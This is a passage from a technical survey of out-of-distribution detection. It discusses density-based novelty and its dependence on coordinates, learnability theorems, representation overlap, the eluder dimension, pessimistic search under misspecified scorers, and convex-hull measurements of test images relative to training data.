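A perfect density on its own has no such guarantee, as Zhang and colleagues showed with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. They treated the generator as the true source of the images, so they knew the density exactly. They then briefly trained a second generator on 40,000 of the first one's images. The exact density separated the first generator's images from photographs of celebrities with an AUROC of 0.96, while the second generator's cruder estimate reached 0.98. The errors in the estimate happened to lower the density of the celebrity photographs more than that of the generated images.

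Zhang and colleagues also object to Le Lan and Dinh's argument. A point outside the support, where the density is zero, remains outside under any continuous invertible map, so no change of coordinates can rank it above familiar points. They think this covers most cases of interest, because nobody expects a source of animal and vehicle photographs ever to produce a house number. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images would make the density positive everywhere. The objection is mathematically correct, but using it in a detector requires knowing where the support ends.

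### What training data alone can teach a detector

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when a method that sees only training data can succeed. They consider collections of pairs, where each pair has one training source and one OOD source. Detection is learnable for a collection if, as the sample grows, some algorithm's error approaches the lowest error its class of models allows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

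If the collection includes all possible pairs, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases. When the training data have a single class and the detector is a standard neural network, one pair of overlapping sources makes detection unlearnable. Even if no pair overlaps, standard networks can learn to detect every possible OOD source only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet that condition, but there are about $10^{7{,}398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a guarantee that holds as the sample grows without limit has little practical use.

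Fang and colleagues also found what success requires when the collection has finitely many training sources and the inputs are bounded. For each training source, a single rule must perform nearly as well as possible both at accepting that source and at rejecting every OOD source paired with it. This again requires restricting the alternatives in advance, but they can be a whole family instead of just one.

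*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* relaxes the requirement by letting the necessary sample size differ from pair to pair. Knowing that the supports don't overlap is still not enough, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs. The space between two training points might belong to either source. If a share $\alpha$ of incoming inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all pairs with separate supports. With 10% OOD inputs, this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% from accepting every input.

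The paper's positive results need stronger assumptions. If the two supports are more than a known distance apart, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training point. This is Devroye and Wise's union of balls, with a radius that no longer has to be guessed. Detection is also learnable if the density of either source can't change faster than a known rate. If the training source has a density and its support is convex, accepting the convex hull of the sample works once the sample is large enough, but in high dimensions that sample would have to be enormous.

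These assumptions all depend on the coordinates. Rods with widths of 0.05 and 0.1 are as far apart as rods with widths of 0.9 and 0.95, but on the stiffness scale the first gap is 0.00009 and the second is 0.16. Half a ring is not convex when plotted by horizontal and vertical position, but it becomes a rectangle, which is convex, when plotted by distance from the center and angle. Whether two supports overlap is the same in all coordinate systems related by continuous invertible maps, but an assumption about overlap is not enough on its own.

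### Watanabe and Goodman on similarity

The same difficulty has an older form that involves no densities. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe stated what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling, that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (Blumson, 2022) sets out the proof using predicates, which are descriptions such as "is white".

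The number a die shows can be described with six basic predicates, from "shows 1" to "shows 6". Joining them with "or" in every possible way gives $2^6 = 64$ predicates, counting the contradictory one that nothing satisfies. A die showing 5 satisfies the 32 that include "shows 5". It shares 16 of these with a die showing 6, since each of the other four numbers can be either included or left out. A die showing 1 and a die showing 6 also share 16. With $n$ basic predicates, any two different results share $2^{n-2}$.

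Most people would give "shows more than 4" more weight than "shows 1 or 6". Blumson recommends weighting properties in this way, by how natural or important they are. But counting properties does not determine the weights, and whether some features are natural enough to do so is partly an empirical question.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that importance could provide a fixed standard. His *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) describes three glasses, which contain water, hydrochloric acid, and water with a drop of red dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third. A detector trained on plain water, using a representation that records only colour, would classify the acid as in-distribution and the dyed water as out-of-distribution.

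Goodman posed a puzzle about induction using the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain time, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the past examples fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined later. A blue emerald first examined after that time differs from the past examples in colour, but it is grue, as they all are. Goodman (1984) concluded that a valid inductive inference requires "right categorization" as well as the right formal relations between statements.

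Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a time depends on which words people start with, so the time in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is artificial. People who grew up with "grue" and a counterpart, "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue before the deadline and bleen after it. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

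Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that if two descriptions of the world are perfectly symmetrical, they are different notations for the same physical facts. Density ratios fit this argument well, because the verdict stays the same if one translates both the training distribution and the alternative into new coordinates. A density-based verdict changes because the method translates only the data and then measures volume in a new unit. But Norton's argument doesn't identify the right categories, so it doesn't help someone who has only the training data and must decide which differences count.

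### Whether realistic coordinates cause the problem

Le Lan and Dinh largely accept the objection that nobody uses coordinates designed to fool a detector, but they answer that many inputs come from processes that nobody designed for novelty detection either. For example, manufacturers tuned the colour response of film and sensors to reference photographs, and software compresses bright and dark areas or shrinks images in arbitrary ways.

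They also built an example with ordinary pixel values. Of 15,625 pixels, nearly all look black, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 10. About one in a thousand is white, with values between 255 and 256, and about one in ten thousand is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. (The paper prints a much smaller share for white, but only 1 in 1,001 produces the densities it reports.) A viewer immediately notices the white pixels. But although white pixels are about a thousand times rarer than black ones, their range of values has a thousandth of the volume, so the two have the same density. A detector that knows the exact density therefore flags only the grey pixels.

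This shows that standard coordinates can fail, but the distribution is as contrived as any warped coordinate system, so it is weak evidence that they often do. A better reason for concern is that people commonly use several nonlinear scales for the same quantity. Image files usually store brightness as roughly the 1/2.2 power of light intensity, while some software works with the intensity itself. Suppose two photographs each consist of 3,072 numbers, and every stored value is 20% higher in one than in the other. Converting both to intensities lowers the log-density of the brighter one by about 672 nats relative to the darker one, or 0.32 bits per number. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the exact density and the cruder estimate differed by an average of only 0.22 bits per number on the true source's images.

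Some changes of scale matter less. A linear change of units divides all densities by the same constant, which preserves their ranking, and a mildly nonlinear change reverses the ranking only of points with similar densities. One can test a judgment of typicality by repeating it on other scales already used in the field. If the judgment changes, the density mostly reflected the choice of scale.

The problem is harder to check in a neural network's features, because training sets their scales for another purpose. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the problem would remain even if the features kept only relevant information and each one measured something meaningful. The width, weight and stiffness of a rod are all meaningful, but which rods count as typical still depends on which of these is measured.

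## Theory: what a representation discards, and novelty relative to what a scorer can express

A rod's width, weight and stiffness each determine the other two, so switching between them loses no information. Most representations do lose information. An embedding that turns a photograph into a few hundred numbers must give some different photographs the same features, and a detector that uses only those features cannot tell them apart. Whether this matters depends on the objective. Discarding a rod's material matters for predicting its strength, but not for checking whether it fits a hole.

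### A feature map can only bring two sources closer

Suppose one factory makes only steel rods and another makes only aluminium ones, with the same distribution of widths. Anyone who knows a rod's material can name its factory, while someone who knows only its width has to guess. Total variation distance expresses this as a number. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources, $P$ and $Q$, assign to the same set of inputs. It is 1 if the sources have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical. For any feature map $\phi$,

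$$\sup_B\left|P(\phi(X)\in B)-Q(\phi(X)\in B)\right|\;\le\;\sup_A\left|P(X\in A)-Q(X\in A)\right| .$$

Each set $B$ of feature values corresponds to the set of inputs that $\phi$ maps into $B$. The left side is therefore a maximum over only some of the sets on the right. This is one form of the data-processing inequality. For the rods, the distance is 1 if the representation includes the material and 0 if it keeps only the width.

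Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the version for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Features never reveal more about an input's source than the input does, and they reveal just as much if the map from inputs to features is one-to-one. If each factory makes half of the rods, a rod's material reveals one bit about its source and its width reveals nothing.

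By the inequality, two sources that separate clearly in an embedding do differ, but two that coincide there may still have no inputs in common. A network can learn an embedding that merges different sources without anyone intending it, which researchers call feature collapse.

### When the features match and the labels do not

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) studies this problem in domain adaptation, where a model has labelled examples from one source but only unlabelled inputs from a second, whose labels it must predict. A popular method trains a representation in which the two sources look alike and the labelled examples are easy to classify.

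Their main example uses points in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The training data fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the new data fill the other two. The label is 1 if the second coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. The two regions share only their edges, but dropping either coordinate makes both datasets uniform between −1 and 1.

In the training data, the two coordinates always have opposite signs, so either one alone predicts the label perfectly. In the new data, they always have the same sign. The rule based on the second coordinate is still always right, but the rule learned from the first is always wrong. (The paper prints the same threshold rule for both coordinates, but the inequality has to be reversed for the first.) Using either coordinate alone as the representation gives zero training error and makes the two sources look identical, so the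 available data give no reason to prefer the second.

Johansson and colleagues prove a bound that shows where the error comes from:

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{weighted training error}+M\cdot\text{missing support}+\eta .$$

The weights give more influence to training examples whose features are common in the new data. Missing support measures how much extra probability the new data place where training data are scarce, and $M$ is the largest possible loss on one input. The last term, $\eta$, is the extra error from inputs that have the same features but different labels in the two sources. For the rule based on the first coordinate, the first two terms are 0 and $\eta$ is 1. We can estimate the first two terms from the available data, but estimating $\eta$ requires labels for the new data.

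If $\phi$ is invertible, $\eta$ is zero, but an invertible map can't increase the overlap between the supports. Johansson and colleagues suggest training representations from which one can nearly reconstruct the input, and conjecture that this keeps $\eta$ small under suitable smoothness assumptions. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, a 2022 follow-up, instead specifies how the sources may differ and derives conditions under which various methods succeed or fail.

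Discarding information can still help. In one standard test, the training images are plain handwritten digits and the new images show digits on top of random colour photographs. The supports don't overlap, yet earlier studies reached more than 55% accuracy on the new images by training on the plain digits alone, and more than 80% by also matching features with unlabelled new images. A representation that ignores the background evidently helps here.

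Matching did harm in another experiment, where the new data were plain digits with some of the ten classes removed. The training data covered all these images, but accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed more classes. When they kept the learned features and refitted only the final predictor with the correct labels, accuracy was almost as high as with full supervision. The features had therefore kept the information about the digits, which suggests that the matching had moved some images towards training examples of the wrong class. An embedding can thus put an input in a misleading position without losing information about it.

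### Why keeping every feature does not work either

Keeping more features is the obvious remedy, but it makes comparable cases harder to find. Statisticians who estimate the effects of medical treatments from patient records add features so that they can compare treated and untreated patients who are alike in every relevant way. Each extra feature also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, and eventually few treated patients have a comparable untreated one. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) opens its discussion of overlap with this tension.

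D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out how severe it is. They examine strict overlap, the assumption that every patient's probability of treatment, given their features, lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed positive $\eta$. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to the one in the previous bound.)

Small differences between groups add up quickly across many features. Suppose half of the patients are treated, and each feature is an independent yes-or-no trait that 55% of treated patients and 45% of untreated patients have. The best guess about who received the treatment is right 55% of the time with one trait, about 84% with 100 traits, and about 99.9% with 1,000. If a researcher using 1,000 traits keeps only patients whose probability of treatment is between 10% and 90%, about 0.2% of them remain.

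The general result concerns the average gap between the two groups' means across $p$ features. With groups of equal size, strict overlap implies

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left|\mu_0^{(k)}-\mu_1^{(k)}\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{v}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)} ,$$

where $v$ is the largest variance along any direction, taken from whichever group has the smaller value. For independent features with variance 1 and $\eta = 0.1$, the average gap can be at most 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. The bound need not shrink if the features are highly correlated, because $v$ can then grow in proportion to $p$.

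The same arithmetic applies to training data and the candidates a search produces. If candidates differ slightly from training data in each of many features, a detector that uses all the features can tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. It would then reject nearly every candidate, including those the scorer judges accurately. Removing features restores the overlap but may also remove information that affects the objective. We can measure the increase in overlap, but we usually can't measure how much of that information was lost.

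D'Amour and colleagues note that if the outcome depends on the features only through some summary of them, overlap in that summary is enough. The ideal representation for a scorer would likewise keep everything the objective depends on and discard the rest. But building it would require knowing which features affect the objective, including where there are no training data.

### Novelty as disagreement between functions

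A different approach defines novelty by what the training data leave undecided about the objective. Given a class of functions that might describe the objective, an input is novel if two functions in the class agree on the training data but differ on that input.

If the class contains only straight lines, the examples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) determine the value at every $x$, so even $x = 1{,}000{,}000$ is not novel. If it also contains cubic curves, $x = 10$ is novel. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows the same effect on a two-dimensional toy dataset, where linear and quadratic classifiers produce different uncertainty maps.

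This definition needs no density or distance, and it gives the same answers after a change of coordinates as long as we translate the functions too. But what counts as novel now depends on the class of functions we choose instead of the coordinates. For example, an engineer who assumes that price is linear in a rod's width and one who assumes it is linear in stiffness will disagree about which rods are novel.

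For linear functions, the standard measure of this kind of novelty is leverage. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features of input $x$, and let the score be a weighted sum of those features. Leverage is

$$h(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top .$$

If the squared differences between two linear functions on the training points sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$, the functions differ at $x$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{h(x)}$. If each training label has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the least-squares prediction at $x$ has standard error $\sigma\sqrt{h(x)}$.

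When the features average zero, leverage is approximately the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of training points. Leverage therefore ranks inputs in the same order as that distance, but it also falls as the number of training points grows. With ten standard normal features, a typical new point has a squared distance of about 10. With 1,000 training points, its leverage is 0.01, and the standard error of its score is a tenth of the noise in a single measurement. The standard error would equal that noise at about 32 standard deviations from the centre. A linear scorer can thus have small error bars far outside its training data, and these are correct if the objective is linear.

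### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, extend this idea to other classes of functions. They imagine a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but must tell them something new each time, something that doesn't follow from her earlier statements. The eluder dimension measures how long she can continue.

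Formally, an input $a$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on earlier inputs $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if every pair of functions $f, g$ in the class that satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(a_i)-g(a_i)\right)^2}\le\varepsilon$$

also satisfies $f(a)-g(a)\le\varepsilon$. Otherwise, $a$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of them. The $\varepsilon$-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, every input is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it. For linear functions with unrestricted weights, an input is independent exactly when its leverage exceeds 1. If the $d$ features and their weights are bounded, the eluder dimension is at most on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

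The eluder dimension can be large even for classes that look simple. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidates has a value of 1 and the rest have 0. Predicting 0 every time is right for 99.9% of random candidates. The VC dimension, the usual measure of how much data a class needs for accurate prediction, is 1, the lowest value for any class that leaves something to learn. But the eluder dimension is about 1,000, because even after 900 candidates have turned out to be 0, any of the other 100 could still be the 1. As in Balkanski and Singer's theorem, accurate predictions on random inputs don't reveal where the best input is.

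Russo and Van Roy study a search that receives feedback on every choice, and they assume that the true function belongs to a known class. They prove that the search's total shortfall from the best possible choices over $T$ rounds is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\dim_E\cdot\log N\cdot T}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $\dim_E$ is the eluder dimension of the class and $N$ measures its size. The average shortfall per choice therefore falls towards zero as $T$ grows. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses a squared variant of the eluder dimension and also treats it as separate from the size of a finite class.

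Neural networks can have a very large eluder dimension. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the eluder dimension of even a single ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the neuron has a high threshold, its output is 0 except in a small region, and a high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many such regions that don't overlap. Observing a 0 in one of them doesn't show what the output is in the others. The lecture notes add that the eluder dimension can overstate how hard a class is to learn, since a different algorithm can learn single ReLU neurons more efficiently.

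### What pessimism guarantees

A search against a fixed scorer usually can't test its choices as it runs. The usual response to uncertainty in this setting is pessimism, which lowers each predicted score by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions.

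The argument is easiest to follow for a single choice. Let $f$ be the objective, $\hat f$ the score and $\Gamma$ the penalty, and suppose that the score's error is at most $\Gamma(x)$ for every candidate $x$. The search selects the candidate $\hat x$ with the highest value of $\hat f-\Gamma$. Then for any other candidate $x$,

$$f(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat f(\hat x)-\Gamma(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat f(x)-\Gamma(x)\;\ge\;f(x)-2\,\Gamma(x) .$$

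The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat x$ has the highest penalised score. If $x$ is the best candidate, the search loses at most twice the penalty at $x$. Uncertainty about the other candidates doesn't affect this bound, so the data need not cover them.

Suppose a laboratory has measured compound A 100 times, with an average result of 1.0, and 1,000 other compounds once each. Each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other compounds all have a true value of 0. The highest of their measurements will be about 3.2, so a search that picks the highest average will almost certainly pick a worthless compound. If the search first subtracts a penalty from each average, equal to 4 divided by the square root of the number of measurements, compound A scores 0.6 and the best of the others scores about −0.8. There is about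 a 94% probability that all 1,001 errors are within their penalties, in which case the selected compound's true value is within 0.8 of the best.

For linear problems, Jin and colleagues set the penalty to $\beta\sqrt{h(x)}$, where $h$ is the leverage with a small constant added to the diagonal of $\Lambda$ so that the matrix is always invertible. They prove that a large enough $\beta$ makes the penalty valid for all candidates at once with high probability. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and dataset on which its expected loss is at least a constant times the sum of $\sqrt{h}$ along the best sequence of decisions. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about $\beta$, which grows with the number of features and the length of the sequence.

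Jin and colleagues call this guarantee "assumption-free" (their quotation marks) because it doesn't require the data to cover every decision or the new strategy to resemble the old one. It still requires that the features be known, that rewards and the probabilities of what happens next be linear in them, and that the data come from the process in which the system will act. They extend the result to kernel methods, which can represent many more functions, but the true function must still belong to a known class. Yu and colleagues, who apply pessimism to reward models, prove their guarantee only in a simplified linear setting.

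### A penalty the scorer cannot express

The importance of these assumptions shows up in a small example. A scorer learns from 1,000 training points with ten independent standard normal features, and each label has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is linear in the ten features. The true objective is linear in them too, except that it also depends on an eleventh standard normal coordinate, $x_{11}$, which the scorer omits:

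$$f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_{10}x_{10}-2\max(0,\;x_{11}-3) .$$

Ordinary testing would not reveal the last term. About 1 in 740 genuine draws has $x_{11}$ above 3, and about a quarter of training sets of this size contain no such point. On new draws from the same source, omitting the term adds 0.0008 to the average squared error, compared with 1 from the noise.

Consider a candidate whose ten features are ordinary and whose eleventh coordinate is 6. The last term lowers its true value by 6 points. Its leverage is about 10/1,000, so the standard error of its score is 0.1, the same as for a typical training point. Increasing $\beta$ doesn't help, because another candidate with the same ten features and $x_{11}=0$ receives the same score and the same penalty whatever $\beta$ is.

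Adding $x_{11}$ to the linear scorer helps little. The squared distance rises from 10 to 46, so the standard error becomes $\sqrt{46/1{,}000}$, or about 0.21. Because the objective is flat in $x_{11}$ for nearly all the training data, the scorer learns a slope close to zero and extends it to $x_{11} = 6$. The table compares these scorers with a third that also has $\max(0, x_{11}-3)$ as a feature.

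| Features of the scorer | Average estimated effect of $x_{11}=6$ | Standard error of the score | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten features | 0 | 0.10 | −6 |
| The ten features and $x_{11}$ | −0.02 | 0.21 | −6 |
| The ten features, $x_{11}$ and $\max(0, x_{11}-3)$ | −6 | about 6.7 | −6 |

The 6.7 is for a training set with the average amount of data above 3. A training set with no points there can't determine the effect at all. In either case, the third scorer's uncertainty is large enough to serve as a warning during the search, because its class includes functions that fit the training data but predict different values for the candidate.

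The second scorer also shows that the same squared distance can indicate high novelty but low predictive uncertainty. With eleven features, the squared distance of a genuine draw averages 11 with a standard deviation of 4.7, so the candidate's 46 is more than seven standard deviations above average. A distance-based detector would flag it. The linear scorer converts the same distance into an uncertainty of 0.21, because under its assumptions a point that far out is still easy to predict.

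A random draw has $x_{11}$ above 6 only about once in a billion times, and raising $x_{11}$ by itself does little to improve the score from any of these scorers. The danger arises when changes that improve the score also raise $x_{11}$. For example, adding chemical groups to a molecule might improve its predicted binding but make it less soluble.

The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the error never exceeds the penalty, and at this candidate it does. Pessimism protects a search from errors that arise because there are too few data to choose among the functions in the assumed class, but not from effects that depend on a missing feature or that no function in the class can represent.

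### When the assumed class is wrong

More data can make this problem harder to notice. With a million training points, the standard errors of the first two scorers fall to 0.003 and 0.007, while the candidate still loses 6 points. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) shows something similar by fitting a straight line to data from a wave-shaped curve. As the sample grew from 15 to 250 points, the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong line.

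Other simulations show how far stated uncertainty can be off. In *Position* (2025), a regression omitted one variable that affected the outcome, and the standard Bayesian intervals missed their stated coverage. Recalibrating them worked when the omitted variable's coefficient was 1 but not when it was 3, partly for numerical reasons. In *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026), a deliberately wrong model of blood clotting predicted peak levels of a clotting enzyme to within 4–6%, but its 95% intervals contained the true curve at only 31–48% of time points, which checking only the peaks would not have revealed.

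Some methods keep the uncertainty from shrinking to zero when the model class is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) does this for models that predict the energies of groups of atoms. For each training point, it finds the parameters with the lowest overall error among those that fit that point exactly. It then considers possible every parameter setting in the smallest box that contains all these solutions. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) instead chooses a distribution over parameters by how well their combined predictions match the data.

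These methods respond to misfit that is visible in the training data, and the worked example has hardly any. A typical training set has one or two points with $x_{11}$ above 3, and the omitted term lowers their labels by an average of 0.57, which is less than the noise.

The other natural remedy is to use a more flexible model class. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that the choice of class stops mattering once the class is expressive enough, but that uncertainty from sparse data is then especially large. A review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

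The third scorer in the table worked because we knew which coordinate mattered and where its effect began. Without that knowledge, we could use a class of functions that allows a threshold at any level in any direction. This class would contain the true objective, but its eluder dimension is exponential, so a penalty large enough to be valid would reject many good candidates along with the bad one. If $x_{11}$ is missing from the representation, even this class gives the same score and the same penalty to candidates that differ only in $x_{11}$.

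## Measurements: are test images inside the hull of the training images?

The theorems about convex hulls concern idealised data, such as draws from a normal distribution, and photographs are distributed very differently. But we can check directly whether a photograph lies in the hull of a training set, which it does if some weighted average of the training images reproduces it exactly. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, either finds such weights or proves that none exist, without constructing the hull.

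Researchers who tested the pixels of standard image collections found almost no test images inside the hull of the training images. They disagree about whether pixels, or even a network's features, are the right representation for this test.

### Pixels and network features

In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, even when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve, the number of training points needed for new points to fall inside the hull grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bent through. So new photographs may still fall outside the hull even if photographs depend on only a few underlying variables.

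The researchers then tested MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs). They reduced each image to at most 147 numbers, either by keeping a patch from the centre or by smoothing and shrinking the whole picture. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they kept more numbers, and it became negligible long before the images reached full size. For ImageNet, 147 numbers are less than 1% of an image. The share can't be higher for full images, because any weights that reproduce a whole image also reproduce its patches and its shrunken version.

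The same researchers looked at ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that represents each image with 512 features. They picked 10, 20 or 30 features at random and counted the test images inside the hull. For comparison, they used a random linear map from the pixels to 512 numbers.

| Test images | Features | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pretrained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
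| MNIST | Random linear map | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR | Pretrained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR | Random linear map | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ImageNet | Pretrained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ImageNet | Random linear map | 81% | 48% | 22% |

With all 512 features, the share of test images inside the hull can't be higher than with 30, so practically no CIFAR or ImageNet test image is inside. Training did not reliably increase the share. At 30 dimensions, more of the digits were inside the hull with the pretrained features than with the random map, but fewer of the photographs were.

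### Why two-dimensional plots are misleading

People often judge whether new data resemble old data by looking at a two-dimensional plot of an embedding. In such a plot, points can appear to be surrounded when they are not. For example, each corner of a cube is outside the hull of the other seven. But if you look at the cube along a long diagonal, six corners form a hexagon and the other two appear at its center.

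Balestriero and colleagues tried eight popular plotting methods, including t-SNE and isomap, on the corners of cubes with eight or more dimensions. Every plot lost the information about hull membership, and most of the errors made points look as if they were inside the hull.

The same thing happens with data that chemists use. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) studies models that predict energies and forces from the arrangement of atoms. In one dataset, the training data are 1,000 configurations of liquid water and the test data are 54 phases of ice. Every test point is inside the hull of the training points when the data are plotted along the two directions in which they vary most, but almost none are inside when 10 to 20 such directions are used. Metals and small gold clusters show the same pattern. For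 four of the elements, a noticeable share of test points stayed inside, but these were exact duplicates of training points.

### How far outside the test images are

If test images were only barely outside the hull, the result would matter little. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured the distances. All MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images were outside the hull in pixel space. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 from the hull, where changing one colour of one pixel by one brightness step is a distance of 1. Two CIFAR-10 training images are 4,838 apart on average, and the two most distant are 13,621 apart. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation.

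Images with shuffled or random pixels lie farther out than real ones, which suggests that the test and training images share structure. The paper reports a gap of orders of magnitude for shuffled images, but that can't be right. Even an image of uniformly random pixels is typically only about 4,100 from the average of many such images, which is inside their hull.

A follow-up by Yousefzadeh (2022), *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the hull. In pixel space, this reduced the classifier's accuracy from above 90% to 33%. The nearest point is a blend of training images, and only 27% of the images in these blends had the same label as the test image. For one photograph of a cat, the four training images that contributed most included a car, a deer and a dog. The drop in accuracy is the opposite of what we would expect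 if the hull marked the region where a model is reliable.

In the network's last hidden layer, which has 64 features, all the test images were still outside the hull, but moving them onto the hull didn't change the accuracy. In this layer, 78% of the images in the blends had the right label. For 78.3% of test images, the hull was also closer than the nearest decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. The cat was 0.51 from the hull and 2.55 from the nearest boundary.

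### The reply from low-dimensional coordinates

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts that test images fall outside the training images' hull in both pixel space and a network's feature space, but objects that the features are a roundabout description of something simpler.

He illustrates this with neurons that each have a bell-shaped response, strongest at one value of a stimulus and weaker on either side. Suppose the stimulus is the position $s$ of a light, and two neurons respond with strengths $e^{-(s-1)^2}$ and $e^{-(s-2)^2}$. The training set has the light at positions 1 and 2, and the test example has it at 1.5.

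| | Position | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| Training example | 2 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.37 |
| Test example | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.56 |

The test example's position is halfway between those of the training examples, so it is inside their hull. In terms of neural responses, the hull is the line segment between (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1). The two responses add up to 1.37 everywhere on that segment but not at the test example, so the test example is outside. The same is true of every other position between 1 and 2, because the responses trace a curve that bulges away from the segment. The segment's midpoint, (0.68, 0.68), is inside the hull even though no position of the light produces it.

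To look for such simpler coordinates in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 neurons in its last hidden layer. He then froze each classifier and trained an autoencoder on that layer's responses. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it. He put the reconstructed responses back into the classifier and checked its accuracy. If a narrow layer of four neurons leaves the accuracy unchanged, four numbers are enough to describe what the classifier uses.

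Between four and eight numbers were enough, and the more accurate classifiers needed fewer. In these coordinates, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images, but with 16 numbers, only about half were.

These shares depend heavily on the number of coordinates, whatever the images are like. For standard normal data in eight dimensions, the depth bounds imply that about 7,400 points are enough to give a draw at the median distance an even chance of being inside the hull. Both training sets have at least 50,000 images, so we would expect most test images to be inside when each is reduced to eight coordinates, even if those coordinates had no special meaning.

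### What the measurements cannot settle

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* found no sign of a low-dimensional space that contains the test images, while Bonnasse-Gahot found such a space. The results are compatible because the first paper used the network's features directly and the second used an autoencoder to straighten them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also concludes that both accounts are probably right. It describes most predictions as outside the hull of the raw data but close to interpolation along the surface the data lie on.

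The studies therefore agree on the facts but disagree about which space to measure in. More measurements of the same kind can't resolve this, since each one requires choosing a space first. Bonnasse-Gahot justifies his choice by the criterion that accuracy stays unchanged, but this guarantees only that the coordinates keep the information needed to tell ten classes apart. They may lose information that another objective depends on. The coordinates also aren't unique. If the encoder transforms them nonlinearly and the decoder reverses the transformation, the reconstructions stay the same, but different images may fall inside the hull.

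Zeni and colleagues tested whether a low-dimensional description was enough to predict energy. They fitted linear models that used the leading directions of variation, adding directions step by step. The models reached their best accuracy only with so many directions that most test points were outside the hull. A small set of linear coordinates was therefore not enough for those models, but the test doesn't rule out a low-dimensional curved description of the kind an autoencoder finds.

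### Text embeddings and later image models

Fewer hull measurements have been published for language models, and they are narrower in scope. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) uses the hull as a working rule for question answering. Its system turns each query into a text embedding and stores the ones a human expert has answered. If a new query is inside the hull of past queries that share an answer, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it asks the expert.

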